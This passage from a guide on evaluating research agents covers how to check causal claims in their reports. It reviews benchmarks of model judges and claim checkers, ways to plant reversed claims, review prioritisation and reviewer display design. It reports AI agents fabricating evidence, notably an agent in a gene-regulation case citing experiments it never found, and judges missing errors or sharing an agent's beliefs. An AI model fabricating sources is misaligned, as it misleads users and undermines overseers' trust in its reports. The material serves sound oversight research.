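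Nemotron often failed even with the passage in its input. It was marked correct in only 21 of its 52 runs, although it answered 89% correctly when given the same passages and questions without search tools. In 19 of the 51 runs that finished normally, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and gave no answer. The scoring program also rejected a few correct answers because they were in bold type.

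The rule for single traces would label all of these as reasoning errors, since the model had the decisive passage. None of the 19 runs without an answer contains a causal claim, so counting them as reasoning errors would make the model look worse at causal reasoning than it is. An evaluator should record missing and unreadable answers separately and turn off the search tools in the supplied-evidence condition.

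### Scoring the answer, the sources and the reasoning

An evaluator can also score the same run in several ways without changing the conditions. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts. Its benchmark has 345 questions about events whose outcomes are now known, such as whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users by a certain date. The agent works from a simulated date in the past and, in most conditions with search, sees only articles published before that date. It gives a forecast, its sources and, in some conditions, a causal graph of the events it predicts will matter.

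There are three main scores. Accuracy compares the forecast with the outcome. Source precision is the share of the agent's sources that appear in a reference set, which another agent compiled after the outcome was known. Key-event recall is the share of the five most important events in a reference graph that appear in the agent's graph with similar wording and a date within seven days.

Six models took part, and the researchers left out questions that a model might have learned the answer to in training:

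| Condition | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no documents | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web search | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search raised accuracy by about 10 points. Having the agent also draw a causal graph lowered accuracy by about 4 points, although the graph makes the agent's reasoning visible. With search and a graph, correct forecasts had better sources than wrong ones (62.6% precision against 48.0%) but only slightly better key-event recall (10.8% against 8.0%). An agent can therefore predict the outcome correctly without identifying the main events behind it.

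The graphs contain arrows, but key-event recall measures only the events, so an agent that drew every arrow backwards would get the same score. It would be easy to add a direction score that counts how often the arrows disagree for pairs of events linked in both graphs. At present, though, there would be few pairs to compare. Each comparison needs at least two matching events in the same graph, and a recall of 9.8% means that agents found about one key event for every two questions. Counting all matching events, not just the key ones, would give more pairs.

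The reference arrows would also need checking first. Human reviewers checked 492 of the reference events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and left 8.7% unresolved. The reviewers judged whether each event was relevant to the outcome but did not check every arrow, so a disagreement between the two graphs could come from an error in the reference graph.

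## Finding causal claims in an agent's report and checking their direction

A reviewer of an agent's long report has to find the causal claims before checking their direction. The claims are scattered among dates, descriptions and recommendations, and many don't contain the word "cause". An evaluator with a prepared question, such as whether the leak caused the timeouts, already knows which claim to check.

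### From a sentence to an arrow

The following steps work for a person, or for a language model that takes each one in a fresh conversation:

1. Mark every sentence that makes or relies on a causal claim. Look for phrases like "driven by", "led to" and "would have avoided". Look at the recommendations too, because advice to limit X in order to stop Y assumes that X influences Y.
2. Rewrite each claim as X → Y, with a specific event on each side, and note whether X is supposed to cause Y or prevent it.
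3. Copy out the exact sentences that the claim rests on. A link to a page isn't enough.
4. Ask whether those sentences say that either event influenced the other.
5. Ask separately which event influenced which. Show the passage and the two events but not the agent's claim, and offer both arrows, "each influenced the other" and "the passage doesn't say".
6. Write down when each event began, and compare the times.
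7. Turn the claim round and check Y → X against the same passage, with the same wording as for the original claim.

Suppose an agent writes this about the shop whose orders database ran out of memory:

> The memory shortage on the orders database was driven by repeated requests from the checkout service. At 2:20, the engineer on duty doubled the number of checkout copies, which led to the database crash. The database must have restarted on its own, because its memory use was back to normal by 2:30. A limit on repeated requests would have avoided the whole outage.

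The first two sentences cite a note by the database team, which reads:

> After the 2:00 update, memory use climbed by two points a minute. By 2:15 the database was short of memory and took 8 seconds to reply, so checkout timed out and repeated its requests. The extra copies of checkout then opened 200 connections, which used up the remaining memory, and the database crashed at 2:21.

The sentence about the restart cites a chart of memory use, and the last sentence cites nothing.

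Each sentence yields one arrow. "Was driven by" puts the effect first, so the opening claim is repeated requests → memory shortage. The "because" in the third sentence introduces the agent's evidence for the restart rather than its cause, so the causal claim is restart → normal memory use. The last sentence implies repeated requests → outage, since a limit on repeated requests could have avoided the outage only if they caused it.

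| Claim | Does the passage link the events? | Direction in the passage | What began first | Does the reverse claim pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests → memory shortage | Yes | Memory shortage → repeated requests | Memory shortage | Yes | Reversed |
| Doubled copies → crash | Yes | Doubled copies → crash | Doubled copies | No | Supported |
| Restart → normal memory use | No | None | Unknown | No | Needs a record of the restart |
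| Repeated requests → outage | No passage | None | Timeouts | No passage | Unsupported |

The times count against the last claim even without a passage. The checkout service repeats a request only after one has timed out, so a limit on repeats couldn't have prevented the first timeouts. (As before, these are the times when things began to change, not the times of the alerts.)

The reverse test also tests the checker. If the checker approves both "repeated requests caused the memory shortage" and "the memory shortage caused repeated requests" based on the same note, it is matching the topic without checking which event caused the other.

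These steps compare a claim with its source, so they can't reveal that the source itself has cause and effect backwards.

### Why an ordinary citation check approves the reversed claim

A citation check usually establishes that the cited page exists and covers the sentence's subject. The agent's sentence would pass this check even though it reverses cause and effect. The database team's note exists and mentions the memory shortage, the checkout service and the repeated requests, and every event in the sentence really happened. The reversal shows only in the connecting words, which are "driven by" in the report and "so" in the note.

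A checker that compares vocabulary would score the reversed sentence higher than a correct one that uses different words. The reversed sentence shares "memory", "repeated" and "requests" with the note, while a correct sentence such as "customers couldn't pay because of a leak" shares almost nothing with it.

Overall citation scores don't show whether a report reverses cause and effect either. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested research agents on 100 report-writing tasks. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy at 66.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at 57.1%, while Perplexity's agent scored 5.3%. A score like this covers names, dates and quantities as well as causes. If a report has 500 cited statements and five of them reverse cause and effect, marking all five wrong lowers its score by one percentage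 point.

### Judges tested on planted errors

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so many teams use a model judge, a language model that grades the agent's work. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested how well such judges notice errors. Their benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each made up of a trace or report from a research agent and a copy with one planted error. A language model made the edits, which had to be small and plausible and leave everything else unchanged. Two people then confirmed that each edit introduced the intended error and no other major one.

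Fourteen models scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the clean version a strictly higher score.

| Kind of error | Pairs | Best judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the trace | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These figures show how often a judge noticed the error enough to lower its mark. Ties count as failures, and a judge that reads a long trace and gives marks from 1 to 5 will often give both versions the same mark. The figures don't separate ties from cases where the judge preferred the damaged version, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin flip. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B had 0% success on reasoning errors, which is hard to explain unless they nearly always gave ties.

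The judges did much better when they had to score a single step of the trace or a single passage of the report:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole trace | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

This is a good reason to check causal claims one at a time. But the evaluators had already picked out the step or passage with the error, so the better results don't measure how well the judges can find it. The judges still missed over 40% of the errors.

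Some errors, such as drifting away from the user's question, were easier to catch in the full text. A causal error can also depend on text elsewhere. A judge that saw only the sentence about limiting repeated requests could not detect that it rests on a reversed claim three sentences earlier.

### Keeping a ledger of claims

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a system that follows each claim through an agent's trace. One language model lists the agent's claims in a ledger, recording where each first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later steps reuse it. Another checks each important claim against the evidence in the trace and grades its support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. After some specialized checks, a final check marks the steps where the agent committed to a poorly supported claim or built on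 it.

The four grades would suit causal claims if "direct" required the passage to state the cause and effect in the same direction as the claim. In the shop's report, the claim about the doubled copies has direct support. The claim about the restart has weak support, because the chart shows a fall in memory use that a restart would explain. The opening claim conflicts with the note, and the closing claim has no support. The ledger would also link the opening and closing claims, so that someone who corrected the first would know to withdraw the advice in the second.

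To test DRIFT, the researchers ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which gave 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into spans, which are stretches of work with a single local goal, such as checking a source. Language models suggested which spans contained harmful errors, and expert annotators checked the suggestions against the full traces. A failed search or a tentative guess didn't count as an error unless the agent later relied on it.

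The annotators found errors in 97.3% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer and in 36.9% of those that ended in a right one, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the claims leading up to it are sound. Errors were much more common where the agents drew conclusions than where they searched. They appeared in 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer, but in only 2.9% of search spans.

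The benchmark, TELBench, consists of 1,000 of the traces with errors, which average about 12 spans each. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged spans that contain errors) with recall (the share of error spans that the checker flags). First-error accuracy, which is stricter, measures whether the checker identifies the earliest error in the trace.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT |
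|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT helps, but it still misses the earliest error in at least three quarters of the traces. On the 400 hardest traces, its best first-error accuracy was 12.0%. DRIFT improved F1 by up to 30 percentage points, but its largest gain in first-error accuracy was 18.5 points, on the easier traces, although the paper's abstract claims gains of up to 30 points on both measures.

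Every trace in TELBench contains an error, so these scores also don't measure how often DRIFT would flag a sound trace. A team that runs DRIFT on every report would need to know this false-alarm rate.

One of the printed cases resembles a causal reversal because the agent attached a true fact to the wrong role. The agent had to identify a snooker match from several clues, including the year the losing player turned professional. It settled on the wrong match and then used the winner's year. Most of the checkers flagged the mix-up between winner and loser but missed the earlier span where the agent committed to that match. DRIFT found all four faulty spans when it used Claude or DeepSeek. A mix-up of cause and effect may be harder to see than this one, since a match report states plainly who won.

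### An agreement of 0.92 on 30 traces

Riddell and colleagues checked the GPT-5 judge that labeled their diagnostic traces. Two of the authors reviewed 30 of the labeled traces, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Like the kappa reported for METER, this measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0.92 is very high, but the paper doesn't specify whether it measures the two authors' agreement with each other or with GPT-5. If it's their agreement with each other, it shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but it isn't evidence that the judge can.

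Even if the figure compares people with the judge, it is weak evidence about causal direction. Checking 30 traces for 16 possible failures gives 480 yes-or-no labels. The judge found about 4.8 failures per trace, so about 144 of the labels would be "yes". At the rates the judge reported, only about 11 of these would be for confused provenance (blaming the component that observed a symptom) or temporal misordering, the two failures closest to causal reversal.

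Suppose the judge missed all 11 and agreed with the reviewers on everything else. Observed agreement would be 469/480, or 97.7%, and chance agreement would be about 58.9%. If kappa pools all the labels, it would be (0.977 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589) = 0.94. A judge that never noticed either failure could therefore score slightly higher than the published figure. To find out whether a judge can recognize reversals, people need to review a sample with many reversals and report agreement on that label alone.

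### No separate category for direction

Neither the 17 error types in REFLECT nor the 18 fault types in TELBench include causal direction. The closest category is temporal misordering, which Riddell and colleagues counted, but it leaves out reversals that don't contradict the recorded times. METER counts causal reversals separately, but in multiple-choice answers, not reports.

A reversed claim in REFLECT could fall under several headings, including "fabrication", which covers false relationships, and "citation groundedness", which covers citations that don't support the claim. REFLECT has 83 pairs with report errors of this general kind, and the best judge succeeded on 51.8% of them. Those pairs also include missing evidence and invented facts, so the success rate on reversals could be much higher or lower.

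A case study in *Time to REFLECT* shows that fair labels for an agent's errors may not record whether it got the causal direction right. A user asked an agent whether the gene p53 regulates the gene myc in fruit flies. The influence could run from p53 to myc, from myc to p53, both ways or neither way. The agent had found a report that making cells produce extra p53 didn't seem to change the level of Myc. Because this was an intervention on p53, the result is evidence against p53 influencing myc, but leaves open whether myc influences p53. The agent's answer underplayed this result and appealed to "recent large-scale genomic experiments" that the agent had never found. The paper classifies the neglected result as omitted evidence and the imaginary experiments as fabrication.

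These studies suggest that automatic checkers miss many errors, but the studies don't measure how many reversed claims a checker would catch. They also don't include the GPT-6 models, which did best at finding causes by experiment in ACED.

### When the judge believes the same thing as the agent

The opening claim in the shop's report is wrong but plausible. Engineers often write about repeated requests that overload a server, so any model trained on their writing will have learned the pattern. An agent might reverse cause and effect in the shop because the reversed account fits that pattern, and a judge familiar with the pattern may approve the claim for the same reason. When GPT-4o answered questions, it often relied on prior knowledge instead of the text it was given, and a model that grades answers could do the same.

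A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 causal claims and 100 of them are reversed. One judge makes mistakes at random, and another tends to believe whatever the agent believes:

| | Judge with random mistakes | Judge with the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims approved | 810 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Reversed claims approved | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
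| Agreement with the agent | 82% | 96% |
| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |

Both judges are right about 90% of the time, but the second misses eight times as many reversals. It also agrees with the agent more often, so a team that took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the wrong judge.

Riddell and colleagues chose a judge that wasn't one of the models they were testing, because models may prefer their own answers. This is sensible, but it protects less against beliefs the judge shares with the agent, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. None of the studies above measures how often a judge approves a reversal because it shares the agent's belief.

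An evaluator can look for shared beliefs in two ways. One is to run the no-documents condition on the judge, asking it for the direction without the note. The other is to edit the passage so that it gives the opposite direction. For example, the evaluator could edit the database team's note to say that checkout began repeating requests at 2:00 and that this filled up the memory by 2:15. A judge that relies on the passage should reject the agent's claim with the original note and accept it with the edited one. If its verdict is the same with both, the judge isn't basing it on the passage.

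### Planting reversed claims

A more direct test is to plant reversals in real reports and count how many the judge catches. The method in REFLECT carries over easily:

1. Choose causal claims that people have checked against their sources.
2. Swap the cause and the effect in each, with as few other changes as possible, and keep the citation.
3. Have someone confirm that the new sentence is fluent, that it contradicts the source and that nothing else has changed.
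4. Run the judge on the altered reports and on the originals. Record the share of planted reversals it flags and the share of correct claims it flags by mistake.

The second sentence of the shop's report would make a good seed. The altered version could say that the database crash led the engineer to double the number of checkout copies. An engineer might naturally do that, and the note mentions both events, so the judge has to read the note closely to reject the altered claim.

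Many seeded reversals will be too easy to catch. If "the fault set off the alarm" becomes "the alarm set off the fault", a judge can reject it from general knowledge without opening the source. The reversals that agents make on their own are more likely to sound plausible, since otherwise the agent might not have made them. A test full of absurd seeds would therefore overstate how well the judge does in practice, and it would completely miss errors that come from beliefs the judge shares with the agent. To avoid this, the evaluator can first show the judge each reversed claim without its source, and keep only those that the judge finds at least as likely as the original. The judge then needs the source passage to reject them.

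Planting more claims gives a more precise estimate of a judge's catch rate. If a judge catches 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The altered reports should be copies kept apart from the real ones, so that a planted claim never reaches a reader who might act on it.

A judge's false alarms need as much attention as the reversals it catches. Suppose a report makes 200 causal claims, 10 of them reversed, and a judge catches 80% of the reversed claims but wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 8 reversed claims and 9 or 10 correct ones. More than half of its warnings would be mistaken, and someone would still have to read the flagged passages to find out which.

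## Deciding which causal claims a reviewer sees, and what to show

At eight minutes per causal claim, a reviewer would need more than 26 hours to check a report with 200 of them, so someone has to decide which claims to check first. The most suspicious claim isn't always the best one to check first, because a mistake in it may do very little harm.

A simple rule ranks claims by how much loss a minute of review can be expected to avoid:

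priority = chance that the claim is reversed × cost of acting on the reversed claim / minutes needed to check it

Suppose the shop's agent makes three claims, with costs in thousands of dollars:

| Claim | Action it supports | Chance of reversal | Cost | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2:00 update caused the memory leak | Undo the update | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Slow replies from support caused the complaints | Retrain the support team | 0.30 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
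| Repeated requests caused the memory shortage | Limit repeated requests | 0.20 | 40 | 8 | 1.0 |

The claim about support is the most likely to be reversed, since a surge in complaints could easily slow the replies, but it ranks last. A reviewer with 18 minutes should check the claims about repeated requests and the update, which avoids an expected loss of $13,000 (0.20 × $40,000 + 0.05 × $100,000). A reviewer who started with the claim most likely to be reversed would only have time to check the claims about support and repeated requests, avoiding an expected loss of $9,500.

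The rule assumes that the reviewer always notices a reversal. If some reversals are harder to notice than others, each claim's priority should also be multiplied by the chance that the reviewer would notice its reversal. When several recommendations rest on one claim, the harms from getting them wrong should be added together, because one check covers them all.

This is ordinary decision arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it on causal claims. The closest published procedure is in *DeepFact*, where Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) chose about 40 claims from each long research report for experts to check. They graded claims from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main conclusion fails without it) and set a quota for each grade. With their example quotas, 40 claims would include 16 from grade 5, 14 from grade 4, 8 from grade 3 and 2 from grade 2. Within a grade, they were more likely to pick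 claims that an automatic checker doubted. The procedure ignores review time, and it grades claims by their importance to the argument instead of the harm that acting on them could do. A passing suggestion to run more copies of the checkout service would get a low grade, even though following it crashed the database.

### Turning the arrow round to find the cost

A reviewer can judge how much a reversed claim would matter by checking whether swapping cause and effect would change the recommended action. Suppose a report says that a worn bearing made a pump vibrate, when in fact the vibration wore out the bearing. If the plant is only deciding whether to replace the bearing today, the answer is the same either way, so the reversal does no harm. If it is choosing between buying better bearings and bolting the pump down more firmly, the reversed claim leads it to buy the bearings, which keep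 failing because the pump still vibrates.

The harm from acting on a reversed claim includes the delay in applying the right remedy as well as any direct damage. A limit on repeated requests is easy to add and fairly harmless in itself, but a team that thinks the limit has solved the problem will leave the leak in place. Actions that are easy to undo, such as restarting one copy of a service, do less harm. The estimate of harm should assume that the claim is reversed, however unlikely that seems, because the rule accounts for the chance of reversal separately.

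### Warning signs

The chance of reversal is harder to estimate. Six signs are good reasons to raise it, though the evidence for them varies:

| Warning sign | Evidence | Does it concern causal direction? |
|---|---|---|
| The source tells the effect before the cause | Older models did much worse on stories told in this order | Yes, but the errors may include denied links, and one newer model closed the gap |
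| The source conflicts with common belief | GPT-4o was much less accurate on stories that did | Partly, because the wrong answers denied a link |
| The supposed cause is dated after its effect | A model judge found this in 16–26% of diagnostic runs | Mostly, but some cases may be spurious links or correct diagnoses |
| The claim blames the component that reported the symptom | The same judge found this in 13–15% of runs | Mostly, but the true source sometimes raised no alert |
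| The recommendation says what "would have" prevented the problem | Gemini 3 Pro chose reversed options in 1.6% of METER's counterfactual questions, against 0.7% for causes and effects | Yes, in multiple-choice questions |
| Only observational data support the claim | A log of faults and alarms can fit both arrows equally well | Yes, but this is a point of logic, not a measurement of models |

The signs about telling order and common belief apply to the source, not to the agent's sentence. When an agent misreads a surprising passage by falling back on common belief, its claim sounds normal, so software that flags only odd-sounding claims will miss the error.

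A cause dated after its effect is the most serious sign of reversal. If the dates record when the events began, the claim is wrong and someone should correct it whatever its priority, but the claim may still be right if they record when alerts went off. A counterfactual recommendation is only weak evidence of reversal, as METER's small difference shows. It is on the list mainly because people tend to act on recommendations.

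Agents can misread observational data by inferring causation from correlation or by reversing cause and effect. Huang and colleagues group both under "causal projection" in their list of errors, which is based on a pilot study of real model failures, but they don't report how common each one is.

A team can use its own reviews to estimate the probability that a claim is reversed, which this evidence doesn't give directly. If reviewers have checked 50 claims whose sources named the effect first and found 10 reversed, 0.20 is a reasonable estimate for the next such claim. Signs of reversal often occur together, so for a claim with two signs, it is better to use the share of reversals among past claims with both than to add or multiply two separate estimates.

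### Whether the model's confidence can guide review

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues give good reasons not to check only the causal claims in which a model reports low confidence. Their paper, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, published in August 2026, tested 12 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on variables from six published causal graphs, in fields such as medicine and ecology. Each model was asked whether one variable directly causes another and how confident it was, from 0 to 100. With five prompt styles, this came to about 2.5 million questions.

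The models often said "yes" when the reference graph had no such arrow:

| Relation in the reference graph | Wrong "yes" answers | Share of these with confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The arrow runs the other way | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| The first variable affects the second only through others | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Any other pair without the arrow | 28.2% | 78.4% |

A reviewer who skipped every claim with a confidence of 80 or more would miss most of the false claims in the top row.

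The 36.0% includes cases where a model said "yes" in both directions, so it isn't a reversal rate. The models also said "yes" to 28.2% of the other pairs, so much of the 36.0% may come from a general tendency to agree. One medical graph with 186 variables, all with code-like names, supplied over 80% of the questions, but the difference between reversed and other pairs appeared in five of the six graphs.

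Kumar and colleagues also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. Stated confidence scored 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence. Some models may have misunderstood the question and given the probability of a causal link. "No, 10" would then be a confident "no", and most of the right answers were "no". This could explain the low AUROC, but the high figures on false "yes" answers would still be no more useful. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to "yes" and "no" scored only slightly better, at about 0.6.

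Agreement between answers did better, with the score rising to 0.77 when the researchers asked the larger models the same question with all five prompts and used the majority's share as the confidence. They report that this advantage wasn't statistically significant, but with only six graphs it could hardly have been. Even a method that wins on all six gets a p-value of 0.031, and correcting for six comparisons between methods raises this to 0.19, the smallest value they report.

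Even so, agreement helps only modestly. Keeping just the links with strong agreement across prompts raised the share of correct ones from 25.0% to 33.1%, so about two thirds were still wrong. A model can give the same wrong answer every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, describes this as a blind spot of consistency checks. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to raise a claim's priority, but a claim with several warning signs is still worth reviewing when the answers agree.

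Offering both causal directions and "no direct link" as answers to a single question didn't reliably help either. On the largest graph, two of the four models tested this way found none of the links that ran from the second variable listed to the first, so anyone who uses this format should ask the question twice, with the variables in each order. All these results are about variable names and descriptions, so applying them to claims that an agent bases on a passage is an extrapolation.

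### The claims nobody flags

Take again the report with 200 causal claims, 10 of them reversed, and a program that catches 80% of the reversals. If it wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims instead of 5%, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not reversed | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Reviewers can find 8 of the 10 reversals by reading the 27 flagged claims instead of all 200. About 30% of the flagged claims are reversed, compared with 1.2% of the others. When a flagged and an unflagged claim take equally long to check, the ranking rule puts the unflagged one first only if mistakenly acting on it would do about 26 times as much harm.

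But someone who reads only the flagged claims can't tell whether the program catches 80% of reversals. If a report had 40 reversed claims and the program caught only 20% of them, with the same rate of false alarms, it would flag 24 claims, 8 of them reversed. Reviewers would see almost the same results as before, but 32 reversals would remain unflagged instead of 2.

A team can tell the difference by checking a random sample of the unflagged claims. A sample of 20 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of the 2 remaining reversals in the first report, and about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 32 in the second. A small sample will therefore usually miss a rare error but reveal a program that isn't working. To measure rare errors, a team can combine samples from many reports. If 150 unflagged claims contain no reversals, the true share of reversals is probably below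 2%.

Reviewers may also read unflagged claims less carefully. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a similar problem with 152 non-experts who looked for cancers in mammograms. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers and, wrongly, 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two versions, the aid showed a message only on the images it flagged. In the other two, it also labeled the rest "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely".

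Overall, people missed more of the cancers that the aid hadn't flagged, and the gap was larger when the aid labeled every image. The best version showed "cancer present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. But when the aid showed "cancer likely" only on suspicious images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain why. The study had no group without an aid, so it doesn't show that people would have found the unflagged cancers on their own, although Patterson and Kunar cite earlier experiments in which people missed more with a failing aid than with no aid.

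If causal claims work the same way, a review screen shouldn't put a green tick next to unflagged claims. *SpanUQ* similarly warns that when some text is highlighted, readers may assume somebody has checked the rest. For the random sample, it seems best to mix unflagged claims with flagged ones and not tell the reviewer which are which.

### Experts with and without a second opinion

Even careful experts can miss false claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, and had research agents write reports on questions the specialists proposed. Among the claims the specialists judged, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which they had made false by altering real sentences.

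Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time. The specialists therefore caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false claims.

The researchers then ran three more rounds. In each, an AI checker judged the same claims and gave an auditable rationale, meaning its evidence and reasoning in a form that someone else could check. Where the checker disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the two sides and decided. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9% as the checkers improved. The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to these counts:

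| Before the specialist's decision | Specialist ended up right | Specialist ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 0 |
| Specialist wrong, checker right | 32 | 8 |
| Specialist right, checker wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the checker's valid corrections and only 17% of its mistaken ones, which suggests that they weighed the evidence instead of deferring to the checker. The 16 claims in the bottom row show a weakness of the method. Specialists looked at a claim again only when they disagreed with the checker, so errors they shared with it went unnoticed. A random sample should therefore include claims on which the reviewer and the checker agree.

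Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, because no comparison group took a second look without the rationales. The planted errors were based on a list that included causal inversion, but Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for it, so the study doesn't show how often an expert would notice that a claim reverses cause and effect, with or without help.

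In the pilot study, specialists' performance got worse over long sessions, and even a slight mismatch between the topic and their specialty made checking slower and less reliable. The minutes in the ranking rule therefore depend on who does the review, so a claim about the database should go to someone who knows it.

### What to put on the screen

For the claim about repeated requests, the reviewer could see this:

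| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Arrow A | Repeated requests → memory shortage |
| Arrow B | Memory shortage → repeated requests |
| Passage | "By 2:15 the database was short of memory and took 8 seconds to reply, so checkout timed out and repeated its requests." |
| When each began | Memory use started to climb at 2:00. The repeated requests began at 2:16. |
| Action at stake | If A is right, limit repeated requests. If B is right, undo the update. |

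The reviewer sees two arrows, labelled A and B in random order. One is the agent's causal claim and the other is the reverse. The reviewer chooses A, B, "each influenced the other" or "the passage doesn't say". The screen shows which arrow is the agent's only after the reviewer has answered, and it can then also show the agent's rationale as a second opinion.

No study has tested this display on causal claims, but research on other kinds of checking offers some evidence for its parts. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people found more cancers when they examined the image before seeing the computer's marks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that reviewers may adopt the agent's framing instead of testing it, so the display hides which arrow is the agent's.

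Showing the passage should help because people check more when checking is easy. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw search results next to a model's answers were better at spotting made-up information, though they had a lower opinion of the system. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the supporting facts helped 63 students verify answers faster. It also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate, so the reviewer should still be able to see the sentences around a highlighted one.

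Showing the dates makes a contradiction easy to notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests pointing these out. Showing the action at stake may also help, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

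Telling reviewers what kind of error to look for probably also helps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts rarely noticed invented citations without a checklist. With a checklist, they found certain kinds of made-up information more often than most other errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that showing people an agent's steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much. So it is better to keep the full trace behind a link.

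Displays of uncertainty carry a similar risk. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Some saw no uncertainty information, and others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word:

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
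|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more, and marking uncertain steps made them check less. Neither improved their answers. The step-by-step version was also an interactive diagram, so its design may have affected the results as much as the level of detail did. The published click rates are inconsistent. People who saw the diagram clicked on 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, so their average can't be the reported 31.8%.

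Other studies have had better results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance when people searched for information. It also points out that readers can misunderstand these highlights, because they show uncertainty about the next word, not about the meaning. This is a particular problem for causal claims, because a phrase could be highlighted when the model gives similar probabilities to "driven by" and "caused by", although both give the same direction. If the model gives "driven by" a high probability, the phrase could reverse cause and effect without being highlighted.
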